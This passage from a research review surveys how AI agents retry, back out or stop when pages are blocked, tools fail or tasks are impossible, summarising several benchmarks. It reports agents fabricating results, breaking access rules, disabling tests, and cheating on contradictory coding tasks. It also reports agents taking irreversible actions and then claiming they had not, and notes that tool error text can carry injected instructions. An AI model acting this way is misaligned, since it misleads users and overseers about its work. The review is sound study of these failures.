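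The success rule depends on what the agent could have reached by legitimate means. Let $C$ be the set of reachable copies, $V$ the set of reachable other versions, and $S$ the set of visited sources that the answer came from. The agent's report contains an answer $y$, a statement $c$ of whether the source is the requested version or another one, and a diagnosis $d$ of the barrier. The actual barrier is $\beta$. The report preserves the user's goal if $G = 1$, where

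$$
G = \begin{cases}
\mathbb{1}[S \cap C \neq \emptyset] & \text{if } C \neq \emptyset \\
\mathbb{1}[\emptyset \neq S \subseteq V] \cdot \mathbb{1}[c = \text{other}] & \text{if } C = \emptyset \text{ and } V \neq \emptyset \\
\mathbb{1}[y = \emptyset] \cdot \mathbb{1}[d = \beta] & \text{if } C \cup V = \emptyset
\end{cases}
$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

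- **A copy is reachable.** The agent must take its answer from a copy. If an archive holds the right release of the trade figures, an answer based on last year's release fails, even if the agent says which release it used.
- **Only another version is reachable.** The agent may use last year's release, but it must say that this is not the one the user requested.
- **Neither is reachable.** The agent must give no answer and correctly identify what blocked it. If only the user can unlock the page, for example by logging in, asking the user to do so is correct.

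A run succeeds only if $G = 1$ and the agent breaks no access rules. In the main test, the prompt does not list these rules, so the agent has to respect the restrictions it encounters on the sites.

The rule is sometimes stricter than a user might be. An agent that searches honestly, misses an obscure copy and admits that it found nothing gets the same score as one that invents a number, although the researchers label the first outcome a "premature abort" and the second a "fabrication".

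### How often agents recovered

The researchers tested 13 models. Average success in the sandbox fell from 89.4% with the page open to 43.7% with it blocked. This table gives results for seven of the models, with sandbox results first wherever a cell has two figures:

| Model | Success, page open | Success, page blocked | Recovery, sandbox / real | Honest reporting, sandbox / real | Rule violations, sandbox / real |
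|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% / 95.5% | 78.2% / 82.6% | 7.1% / 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% / 71.6% | 88.0% / 89.1% | 5.5% / 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% / 80.7% | 68.4% / 47.8% | 11.0% / 31.1% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% / 71.6% | 19.1% / 22.2% | 28.7% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 34.9% | 11.1% / 45.5% | 61.8% / 69.6% | 7.3% / 14.4% |
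| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.2% | 35.6% | 32.4% / 63.6% | 45.3% / 66.3% | 11.3% / 14.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 46.0% | 45.8% / 79.6% | 54.2% / 50.0% | 13.6% / 25.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% / 70.1% | 58.0% / 61.2% | 11.0% / 17.7% |

Recovery here is the share of solvable blocked tasks on which the agent got the information from a copy or another version without breaking a rule. This measure is more lenient than the success rule because the agent does not have to say that it used another version. Honest reporting is the success rate on blocked tasks with no acceptable source.

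How well a model did when the page was open poorly predicted how well it did when the page was blocked. MiniMax-3.1-Flash scored highest of the 13 models on open pages but second lowest on blocked ones.

The 43.7% figure covers all of the sandbox's blocked tasks, half of which have an acceptable alternative and half of which do not. Agents succeeded on 58.0% of the tasks without an alternative, so they must have succeeded on only about 29% of the tasks with one. An agent that always stopped and correctly named the barrier would score 50% overall, higher than eight of the 13 models. It would be useless in practice because it would never try an alternative, so the combined score needs to be read alongside the recovery rate.

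Some agents found a legitimate source and still failed. GPT-6.1-Sol recovered the information in 48.7% of solvable tasks, but by the same calculation it succeeded in about 33%. In the 15% where it recovered the information but failed, it must have used another version without saying so, or used another version when a copy was available.

Agents recovered about twice as often on the replayed sites as in the sandbox (70.1% against 35.2%). The researchers attribute this to the sandbox's misleading search results and longer routes, whereas an ordinary search for a real article's title often finds a free copy. But agents also broke rules in more runs on the replayed sites (17.7% against 11.0%). A sandbox can therefore understate both how well agents find sources in practice and how often they break access rules.

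Agents typically took 3 to 5 steps when the page was open and 7 to 26 when it was blocked but an alternative existed. When no alternative existed and the task was unsolvable, most took even more steps, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged over 37. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged fewer than 10 steps on both kinds of blocked task.

### Finding a route and staying reliable

A model can be better at finding alternatives without being more reliable. Recovery in the sandbox rose from 11.1% with Qwen3-8B to 45.8% with Qwen3.8-27B, but honest reporting fell from 61.8% to 54.2% and rule violations rose from 7.3% to 13.6%. The larger model found many more legitimate sources, but it was also more likely to answer when it should have stopped.

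The researchers attribute the rise in recovery to the model's size, but Qwen3.8-27B is also more than a year newer than Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B, from a generation in between, is nearly the same size as Qwen3-8B and already recovered 32.4% of the time, so most of the improvement came with a newer generation and very little extra size.

Other models show that an agent can recover more often without becoming less reliable. GPT-6.1-Sol recovered slightly more often than Qwen3.8-27B in the sandbox, yet it reported honestly in 78.2% of unsolvable tasks and broke rules in only 7.1% of runs. On the replayed sites, it had the highest recovery rate, at 95.5%, and the second-highest rate of honest reporting.

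Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most reliable of the 13 but only moderately good at finding sources, with a below-average recovery rate of 27.6% in the sandbox. Its high overall score came mostly from stopping correctly. This would suit a user for whom a wrong figure is harmful, but a user who could easily check the result might prefer a more persistent agent.

Across all 13 models, the correlation between recovery and honest reporting in the sandbox is only about 0.2. The two abilities seem largely separate, so a test of one would be a poor measure of the other.

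*AgentHeal* compares different models and does not vary how much any one of them reasons, so its results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. It also prompts every model to write out a thought before each action, so even the instruct models did some reasoning. The newer models generally did better overall, but the benchmark cannot show whether reasoning caused their gains in recovery or their rule violations.

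### A prompt hint and a different harness

The researchers tried two ways of helping DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the sandbox. One was a longer prompt that listed the access rules, suggested official APIs and other authoritative sources, and explained how to report a substitute. The other was running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the benchmark's simple loop.

| Setting | Success, page blocked | Recovery | Honest reporting | Rule violations |
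|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| With the prompt hint | 70.7% | 62.7% | 82.7% | 8.3% |
| In Claude Code | 59.8% | 53.3% | 70.7% | 11.4% |

The hint improved every measure. Some of the gain in success probably came from telling the model how to fill in the report, including when to leave the answer empty. But recovery also rose by more than 10 points, and it does not depend on how the agent describes its source, so the reporting instructions can't explain all of the improvement. The suggestion to try official APIs may have helped the model find routes it would otherwise have missed.

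Rule violations fell only from 11.0% to 8.3% when the prompt stated the rules. Some of the original violations may have occurred because the model hadn't been given the rules, but most persisted once it had.

Changing the harness made little difference. The gain of 2 percentage points amounts to 9 of the 450 blocked tasks, which could easily be chance. The experiment covers only one model and one alternative harness, so other models or harnesses might show a larger gain.

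### Checking a substitute source

Agents in *AgentHeal* often misjudged the sources they found. On sandbox tasks where the best source appeared alongside other versions or look-alikes, they succeeded only 31.9% of the time on average. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded 50.6% of the time.

The simplest check is whether the page contains anything useful, which a 200 status code does not establish. Zhang requested randomly generated addresses that did not exist, and 13.1% of the sites that replied returned a 200 anyway. Some sent their homepage or a list of articles, which could pass for a real page. An agent that guesses the address of an alternative source might therefore mistake such a page for the source.

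A program can catch most such pages without any reasoning. Zhang combined three tests: whether the page has very little text, whether it resembles the site's response to a made-up address, and whether the site has redirected the request to its homepage. Together they caught 86% of unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly rejected about 5% of good ones. The best method that read the page's content, a trained text classifier, caught 5 to 7 percentage points more but wrongly rejected more than twice as many good responses. The harness could run the three tests before the agent sees the page.

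The agent then has to establish that the source matches the user's request. For the trade figures, it cannot rely on a matching title and has to check who published them, which release they come from, whether they cover goods or services, and how the publisher valued them.

Results from an official interface need checking too. Many APIs return long lists in parts, and Song and colleagues warned their agents in the prompt that a response might contain only the first few items. If the statistics office's interface returned 100 trading partners at a time, an agent that made one call would get a valid table with 50 of the 150 partners missing. It could detect the gap by requesting further parts until none remained, or by comparing the sum with the published total.

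However, adding up the rows would not reveal that the table came from the wrong release, because last year's figures also add up to last year's total. To catch this error, the agent needs to compare the table's release date with the one the user asked for, and report the date so that the user can check it.

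## Retrying, backing out and stopping in coding and computer-use tasks

After a failed attempt, an agent can retry, undo what it did and try another way, or stop. Coding agents face this choice constantly, as do computer-use agents, which work through a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Their failed attempts often leave something behind, such as a half-finished installation or an overwritten file, so they can do damage as well as waste time.

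### When another attempt is worth its cost

A simple rule is to continue while the chance that the next attempt succeeds, $p$, times the value of success, $V$, exceeds the cost of the attempt, $c$:

$$pV > c$$

Suppose a coding agent needs a package to process the trade figures, and the installation fails with a connection error. Success would save the user 20 minutes, and each attempt costs the equivalent of 1 minute. The agent considers two explanations equally likely: the package server is briefly overloaded, or the harness has cut off network access. If the server is overloaded, each retry has a 60% chance of working. If the network is cut off, no retry will work. (All of these numbers are invented.)

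The first retry has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of success. That is worth 6 minutes on average, so the agent should try. If the retry fails, a lasting fault becomes more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault is temporary falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

and it keeps falling with each further failure:

| Retry | Probability that the fault is temporary | Chance that the retry works | Average value | Worth 1 minute? |
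|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 6.0 minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 29% | 17% | 3.4 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 14% | 8% | 1.7 minutes | Yes |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | 0.7 minutes | No |

The agent should therefore give up after three retries. An agent that learned nothing from its failures would keep estimating a 30% chance of success and never stop retrying.

An agent should stop retrying sooner when it has another option. Suppose it could write the code without the package, which would take 5 minutes and work 80% of the time. That option is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 minutes, so a successful retry gains only 9 minutes over it. The third retry is worth about 0.7 minutes, so the agent should switch after two.

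The rule accounts for only the next step, so it undervalues actions that provide information. Testing whether the machine can reach the network at all cannot install the package, but it would show whether retrying makes sense. In the version with no alternative, a reliable 12-second test would save nearly 2 minutes on average compared with retrying up to three times.

### Agents that have seen enough and keep going

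Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found that coding agents often continue long after the evidence shows they should stop. They added twelve kinds of problem to 102 software repairs that agents could otherwise attempt normally, and collected 19,371 runs from eight models. One problem was a missing package that the agent could not install.

For each lasting problem, the researchers defined the evidence an agent needed to know it was stuck. With the missing package, the agent had to have both seen an import error and tried to install or download the package. Agents reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average, out of a maximum of 80.

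When only outside help could fix the problem, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% of runs they continued until they ran out of steps. The step limit was generous, since 98.5% of runs with no problem or a temporary one finished within it. Most of the agents that ran out of steps therefore had the information they needed but did not act on it, much like agents that notice a wrong value and use it anyway.

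Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from about a third to 6.7%. This drop suggests that many agents could recognize an impasse but had no obvious way to act on it until the tool made clear that not finishing the task was acceptable. The tool made almost no difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. It also led agents to hand over a few tasks when they would have recovered on their own.

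Some agents tried actions the researchers class as unsafe, such as disabling the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, partly because most of the steps in a long run come after that point. An agent that stops on time therefore has fewer chances to break a rule. With the handover tool, the share of runs with an unsafe attempt after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

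Agents that stopped on time did not always write a useful report. The agents almost always named the problem and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their messages only partly described what they had already done and whether they had tested their work, which the next person would need to know.

### Thinking instead of testing

An agent can also misjudge its chances by reasoning about its environment without testing it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, ran 19 models on real software issues and used a language model as a judge to score about 4,000 runs from 0 to 10 for this tendency. The judge scored runs on three signs: long planning with little action, several dependent actions sent at once without waiting for results, and giving up on the basis of a prediction. It did so without information on whether the runs had succeeded. Four experts also scored 20 runs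 by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower for other models. Differences in general ability could explain much of this, since smaller models tended to score higher and are also worse at fixing software.

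Repeated runs of one model give better evidence. OpenAI's o1 resolved 21.0% of issues at low effort. When the researchers ran it twice on each issue and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it resolved 27.3%. The model and the issues were the same, so the score is related to success, although the judge may just have recognized runs that were going badly.

The comparison between reasoning models and other models is less clear. The paper's text describes the reasoning models' scores as nearly three times as high, but the averages it reports differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Closer comparisons give mixed results:

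| Comparison | Average overthinking scores |
|---|---|
| All reasoning models / all other models | 3.5 / 2.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen / Qwen2.5-Instruct, three sizes of each | 6.7 / 5.0 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) / Qwen2.5-32B | 2.28 / 2.31 |
| o1 at high effort / o1 at low effort | 2.43 / 2.77 |

Only the last row varies effort within a single model, and there more reasoning went with *less* overthinking. High effort also raised o1's success rate to 29.1%. The newer effort sweep in ScrambleToolBench fits this result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit early at low effort but rarely at high effort. Overthinking in Cuadron and colleagues' sense is therefore a failure to use feedback, and a model can think for a long time without overthinking.

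The way an agent calls tools mattered more than effort. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The score doesn't penalize futile retries. Cuadron and colleagues' example of a run that deserves a 0, the best possible score, is a model that keeps retrying similar settings and waits for the result each time. An agent could therefore attempt the same hopeless installation fifty times and still score 0.

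### Long chains of thought on failed attempts

The length of a chain of thought might show when further work no longer helps. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed public data on three sets of puzzles that both people and six open-weight reasoning models attempted. The main set has 400 visual puzzles, which people solved by editing a grid.

Models tended to produce longer chains of thought on puzzles that took people longer. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", relative to their length.

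Some people who failed stopped early, while others put in a lot of work and still got the wrong answer. The median number of edits to the grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed human attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

The pattern was similar on questions about everyday physical and social situations, though the human difference there could be due to chance. It was less clear on problems about relations between items. When Wang analysed people and models separately on these problems, successful attempts were longer for both, but the models' result is uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors.

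This evidence doesn't show that agents should stop whenever their reasoning gets long. Each model answered each puzzle once, so the comparison is largely between different models on the same puzzle, and a weaker model that also writes more would produce the same pattern. Long reasoning may also be a result of difficulty rather than a cause of failure, in which case a strict limit would cut off some attempts that were about to succeed. To test this, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same puzzles and measuring whether accuracy keeps rising with the limit.

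Wang also gives a stopping rule for thought that closely resembles the one for attempts. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value of stopping after $t$ units of thinking with the best answer available, and let $\kappa$ be the cost of one more unit. Thinking further is worthwhile if

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] > \kappa$$

People and models might apply this rule differently because they expect different amounts of progress or value it differently. For example, a model may keep writing after its chance of being right has stopped improving if training has rewarded features of long answers.

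Unlike these puzzles, an agent's task may also require a new observation. For example, an agent can't learn through reasoning alone whether a package server is back online.

### Returning to a good state after an error

Before trying another approach, an agent may need to undo the last one. For example, a failed installation can change the versions of other packages and break code that used to work. Coding agents can often restore files from version control, but a computer-use agent may have to find its way back through menus and windows.

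In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) first measured how useful it would be to return to an earlier state. They took desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored a state from partway through and let it continue. This worked better than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only a few more attempts. The result shows the benefit of a perfect undo that the researchers performed for the agent.

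They then tested whether agents could get back by themselves:

1. They recorded a successful run and replayed its actions several times, keeping it only if it succeeded every time.
2. They chose a point in the run as the target and had a model take the task off course from there.
3. They gave the agent up to 10 steps to get back to the target.
4. They replayed the rest of the original run. The agent had recovered only if the task then succeeded and the screen had matched the target.

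The replay matters because two states can look identical and still differ, for instance if the agent has changed a hidden settings file.

Agents rarely returned to the earlier state when left to continue the task. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers told agents to go back and showed them the state to return to, the recovery rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Without this instruction, some agents counted as failing only because they found a new way forward from the bad state instead of returning to the earlier one. But the agents' written reasoning suggested that they seldom tried to go back.

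The instruction helped general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the most, and helped two models with extra training in computer use less. Bang and colleagues suggest that practising only on runs that move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back, but the models differ in many other ways. The experiments do not vary how much any one model reasons.

Adding the ability to go back had little effect on success in whole tasks:

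| Model | Success without going back | Success with going back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure averages two runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The two models that did worse were also the two that were poor at going back, which fits the researchers' view that a bad attempt to undo an error can add new ones. In one case, the agent should have returned to an open font menu, but a terminal window covered the screen. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as though the menu were still there.

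### How often agents stop when they should

Sometimes neither a retry nor an undo will help, and the agent should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask the user. For example, the request might lack a detail, two records might contradict each other, or a tool might fail partway through. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

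The 17 models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have stopped. The best two had almost the same overall score but opposite strengths:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should stop | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

Among the tasks that each model could do with a working tool, GPT-5 stopped correctly in 100% of cases when the tool failed and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96%, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. These figures are rough, because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran every task once. Models did much worse with contradictory evidence, passing only 28% of those pairs on average. This difference resembles the one between open and silent errors, since contradictory records produce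 no error message.

As in the software repairs, agents often saw the problem and continued. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already received a tool result showing it. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent should therefore check whether it can finish a task before taking a step it can't undo.

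Agents also failed to report accurately. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have stopped, they held back from the action but did not clearly say so. In 2.6%, they took the action and then told the user they had not, which is worse because the user has no reason to check.

Being good at tasks did not make a model better at stopping. On a given pair, a model that acted correctly was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly (average correlation −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping more reliably, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

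Another benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang, adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible. According to Liu and colleagues, it measures whether and how quickly agents stop. Speed matters because an agent that stops after 70 useless steps has still wasted most of its budget.

*AgentAbstain* compares different models, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* provides more direct evidence by varying reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 mini was hardly better at leaving working code alone at extra-high effort than at low effort. Telling agents to reproduce a bug before fixing it did help, but it also made them leave the code alone when someone had only partly fixed a bug. The effort result comes from one small model, so it does not rule out a benefit, but it gives no reason to expect that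 more effort will make agents better at recognizing when to stop.

### Tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating

An agent that will not stop may break the rules of a task to finish it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any solution that passed the tests had broken the instructions.

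GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software repair tasks in which researchers had changed one expected test result, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with one changed result. Among the models tested, stronger ones generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

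When agents could submit several solutions and see which tests had failed, their average success rate on the original, solvable repairs rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the contradictory ones also rose, from 33% to 38%. When a repair has no honest solution, further attempts only give the agent more chances to cheat.

A clear way to stop also reduced cheating here. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The reasoning models ran at medium effort or with a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, so the experiment does not show whether more reasoning would have changed how often they cheated.

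Those models are now more than a year old, and some of their successors cheat rarely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, and that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

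| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, where cheating was the only way to pass, so they do not show that OpenAI's models improved from 54% to 0.8%. They also come from different models rather than one model at several effort levels. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, is one of the models whose thinking users cannot turn off, so a model can reason on every task and still rarely cheat.

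## What error messages, prompts and training contribute

Two agents running on the same model can react differently to the same 403 error, for example if one harness passes on only the code and the other adds a sentence of advice. Developers can also add software that steps in when an agent is stuck, or train a model on examples of recovery. Researchers who overlook these differences may wrongly attribute their effects to reasoning.

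### The same error, delivered differently

Woo and colleagues kept the failure fixed and changed only how the model received it. They wrote 60 scenarios in which an agent called a lookup tool, such as one for flight times, and the call failed. Each scenario had a temporary, a fixable and an unrecoverable version. The model received the error in one of four forms:

- in the tool's reply, as harnesses normally send it;
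- in the tool's reply, followed by a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed";
- in a note at the end of the user's request, which described the failed call and replaced the original call and reply;
- in the same note, followed by the advice.

This table shows how often three of the models took the right action, with 60 conversations behind each figure:

| Model | Right action | Tool reply | Reply with advice | Note | Note with advice |
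|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retry | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stop | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retry | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stop | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retry | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stop | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B rarely retried after a temporary failure when the error appeared in the tool's reply, even with advice. It always retried when the error appeared in a note, but without advice, the note also led it to repeat calls it should have abandoned. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again after almost every error, so its high score on temporary failures is weak evidence of good judgement.

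Stronger wording did not help Llama-3.1-8B. Even with the line "Do not call any tool again" in the note, it did not stop in any of the 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the researchers left the failed call in the conversation and added a new user message after it.

A second experiment tested this last arrangement more widely, with 13 models in all. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, the arrangement raised the share of correct actions by 34 percentage points over the ordinary tool reply for both models tested. Because the advice states the right action, the improvement shows that the models could follow a diagnosis, not that they had become better at making one.

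These effects can be much larger than the differences Kraishan found between reasoning models and their siblings, such as 10 points in how often they changed their next action. The measures differ, but the comparison shows how easily delivery could distort a study of reasoning. Using one harness for every model does not fully solve the problem, because each model has its own template for turning a conversation into text. For example, Gemma 4's template puts a tool's result in the same turn as the call.

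The program that runs the model can also affect performance. With the same compressed weights and no fault, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of ToolMaze tasks in Woo and colleagues' program and 24% in llama.cpp, a widely used alternative.

### Advice from software that has to guess

In those experiments, the researchers knew what kind of error they had caused, but a real harness has to infer it. Woo and colleagues therefore wrote rules that classify errors by their wording, and fixed the rules before testing them on ToolMaze. The added advice raised success on open errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain for the smaller models came from temporary failures.

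The rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's open errors, no advice for 66.3% and the wrong advice for 3.9%. Success was another 17 to 19 points higher when the researchers supplied the exact kind of each fault instead. On Kraishan's tasks the rules made no measurable difference, partly because they gave no advice about a missing tool, the one fault that clearly lowered recovery there.

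A small test with a coding agent resembles the trade example. The agent had to fetch data from a service that always returned a 403 and a message that a token was required. Two models attempted six such tasks each:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Both, with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Wrote a file of invented results | 33% | 50% | 0% |

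With the advice, the agent gave an honest report every time instead of retrying in vain or fabricating, though 12 runs are too few for precise estimates. Because the advice is to tell the user about every permission error, it would also have stopped an agent that could have found the same figures elsewhere.

This kind of advice has two risks. A note that recommends a retry could make an agent repeat a payment that had already gone through. The note also copies the tool's error text into a user message, so a malicious tool could give the agent instructions that appear to come from the user.

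### Stepping in when an agent is stuck

Other methods respond to a pattern of failure rather than a single error. An early example is Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a critique of what went wrong and restarts the task with the critique in its prompt. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) reports that Reflexion reached 97% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, after 12 attempts and with two worked examples. But the critique helps only on the next attempt, so it is little use to an agent that has one chance to complete a booking.

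ReflexGrad and two other newer methods act during the attempt. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that can go back several steps, and *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reuses lessons from earlier repairs.

| Method | Trigger | Response | Success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReflexGrad's slow diagnosis | Five low scores for progress in a row | Finds a cause and writes a new plan | 69.4% → 88.1% (household tasks, GPT-5) |
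| BEAP-Agent's backtracking | A model judges that the current path is blocked | Returns to an earlier screen and plans around the failed path | 26.3% → 28.2% (desktop tasks, GPT-4o with a smaller model) |
| Sentry | An invalid action, a loop, a stall or an unsupported claim | Asks for a correction or supplies lessons from earlier repairs | 20% → 30% (software repairs, Qwen3.5-9B) |

Most failures in these tests were the agent's own mistakes, not blocks, so the tests are indirect evidence about how agents recover from a 403 error or a missing tool.

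#### ReflexGrad

In ReflexGrad, a language model scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress. Every three steps, further calls to the model revise the agent's written instructions based on what just happened. If five scores in a row are below 4, the slower diagnosis begins and produces a plan of one to three subgoals. The revisions then pause for five steps so the agent can carry out the plan.

In one example, an agent had to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It took the tomato from the fridge and tried to heat it on the stove, which does not work in the simulation, and its steps scored 2, 2, 1 and 1. The diagnosis was that heating requires a microwave. The agent went to the microwave, heated the tomato and finished the task by step 11. (The diagnosis in this example begins after four low scores, although the stated rule requires five.)

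The complete method raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 35.1% to 75.4%. The regular revisions alone produced more than half of each gain.

ReflexGrad also calls the model much more often, about 100 times per task with Qwen3-8B, so some of its gain may come from extra reasoning. How it organizes those calls seems to matter too. Tree of Thoughts, which compares several possible actions at each step, made about as many calls and had a worked example, but reached only 69.7%.

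A diagnosis helps only if the model knows how to fix the problem. In one set of runs, Qwen3-8B did not know which appliance to use in 21 of the 33 tasks it failed. It could tell that the food was not heating, but did not know that it had to use the microwave.

#### BEAP-Agent

Lu and colleagues designed BEAP-Agent to go back several steps because an agent often discovers a mistake only after taking further steps that depend on it. After each action, a tracker (GPT-4o in their tests) updates the plan and decides whether to continue, go back, give up or finish. To go back, the agent uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, and the tracker checks whether it has reached the earlier state. The agent then makes a new plan that avoids the failed path.

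BEAP-Agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts reached a valid earlier state. Backtracking raised overall success by only 1.9 percentage points, or about 7 of 369 tasks, which could be chance. Bang and colleagues also found little overall benefit from letting agents backtrack. BEAP-Agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its low success rate doesn't show how well current agents would do.

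#### Sentry

Sentry checks whether each action is valid and examines the agent's last five steps for loops, stalls and unsupported claims. If an action is invalid, the agent has to correct its format. For the other problems, Sentry adds up to five lessons from earlier failures of the same kind to the conversation. A model then assesses from the next ten steps whether the agent has recovered, and Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has.

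Ji and colleagues tested this by copying 200 runs at the point where Sentry would supply lessons. One copy received the lessons and the other continued without them. Of the copies that received lessons, 60.5% recovered, compared with 33.5% of those that didn't. The final score was better with lessons in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

The timing of the advice mattered. On a set of online shopping tasks, an agent earned an average reward of 0.364 when it saw lessons only after a failure, but 0.296 when the complete list also stayed in its prompt throughout. In one case, rules about recovering from bad searches led an agent to keep comparing products after it had found the right one. But permanent advice can also help. AgentHeal's prompt hint raised one model's recovery by more than 10 points.

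Getting an agent to change course doesn't always get the task done. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) studied coding agents that received reminders when they repeated themselves or persisted with a failing strategy. After reminders about a failing strategy, the agents made a substantive change in 62–91% of cases, depending on the setting. But their overall success rate on 90 bug-fixing tasks stayed close to that of agents without reminders.

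### Training on examples of recovery

Developers can also train recovery into the model. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of agents using tools and cut each one off at its first failure. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent retried, changed the call, switched tools or stopped. This produced more than 50,000 training examples, about 80% of them with failures.

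The training objective gives extra weight to the recovery steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term penalizes the model for departing from the examples. The second applies the same penalty to the text after a tag that marks a recovery, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight. When the trained agent encounters an error, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and applies the matching remedy.

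Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate on the researchers' own test rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract gives 89.86%). Part of the gain came from the lookup:

| Model | Recovery before training | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
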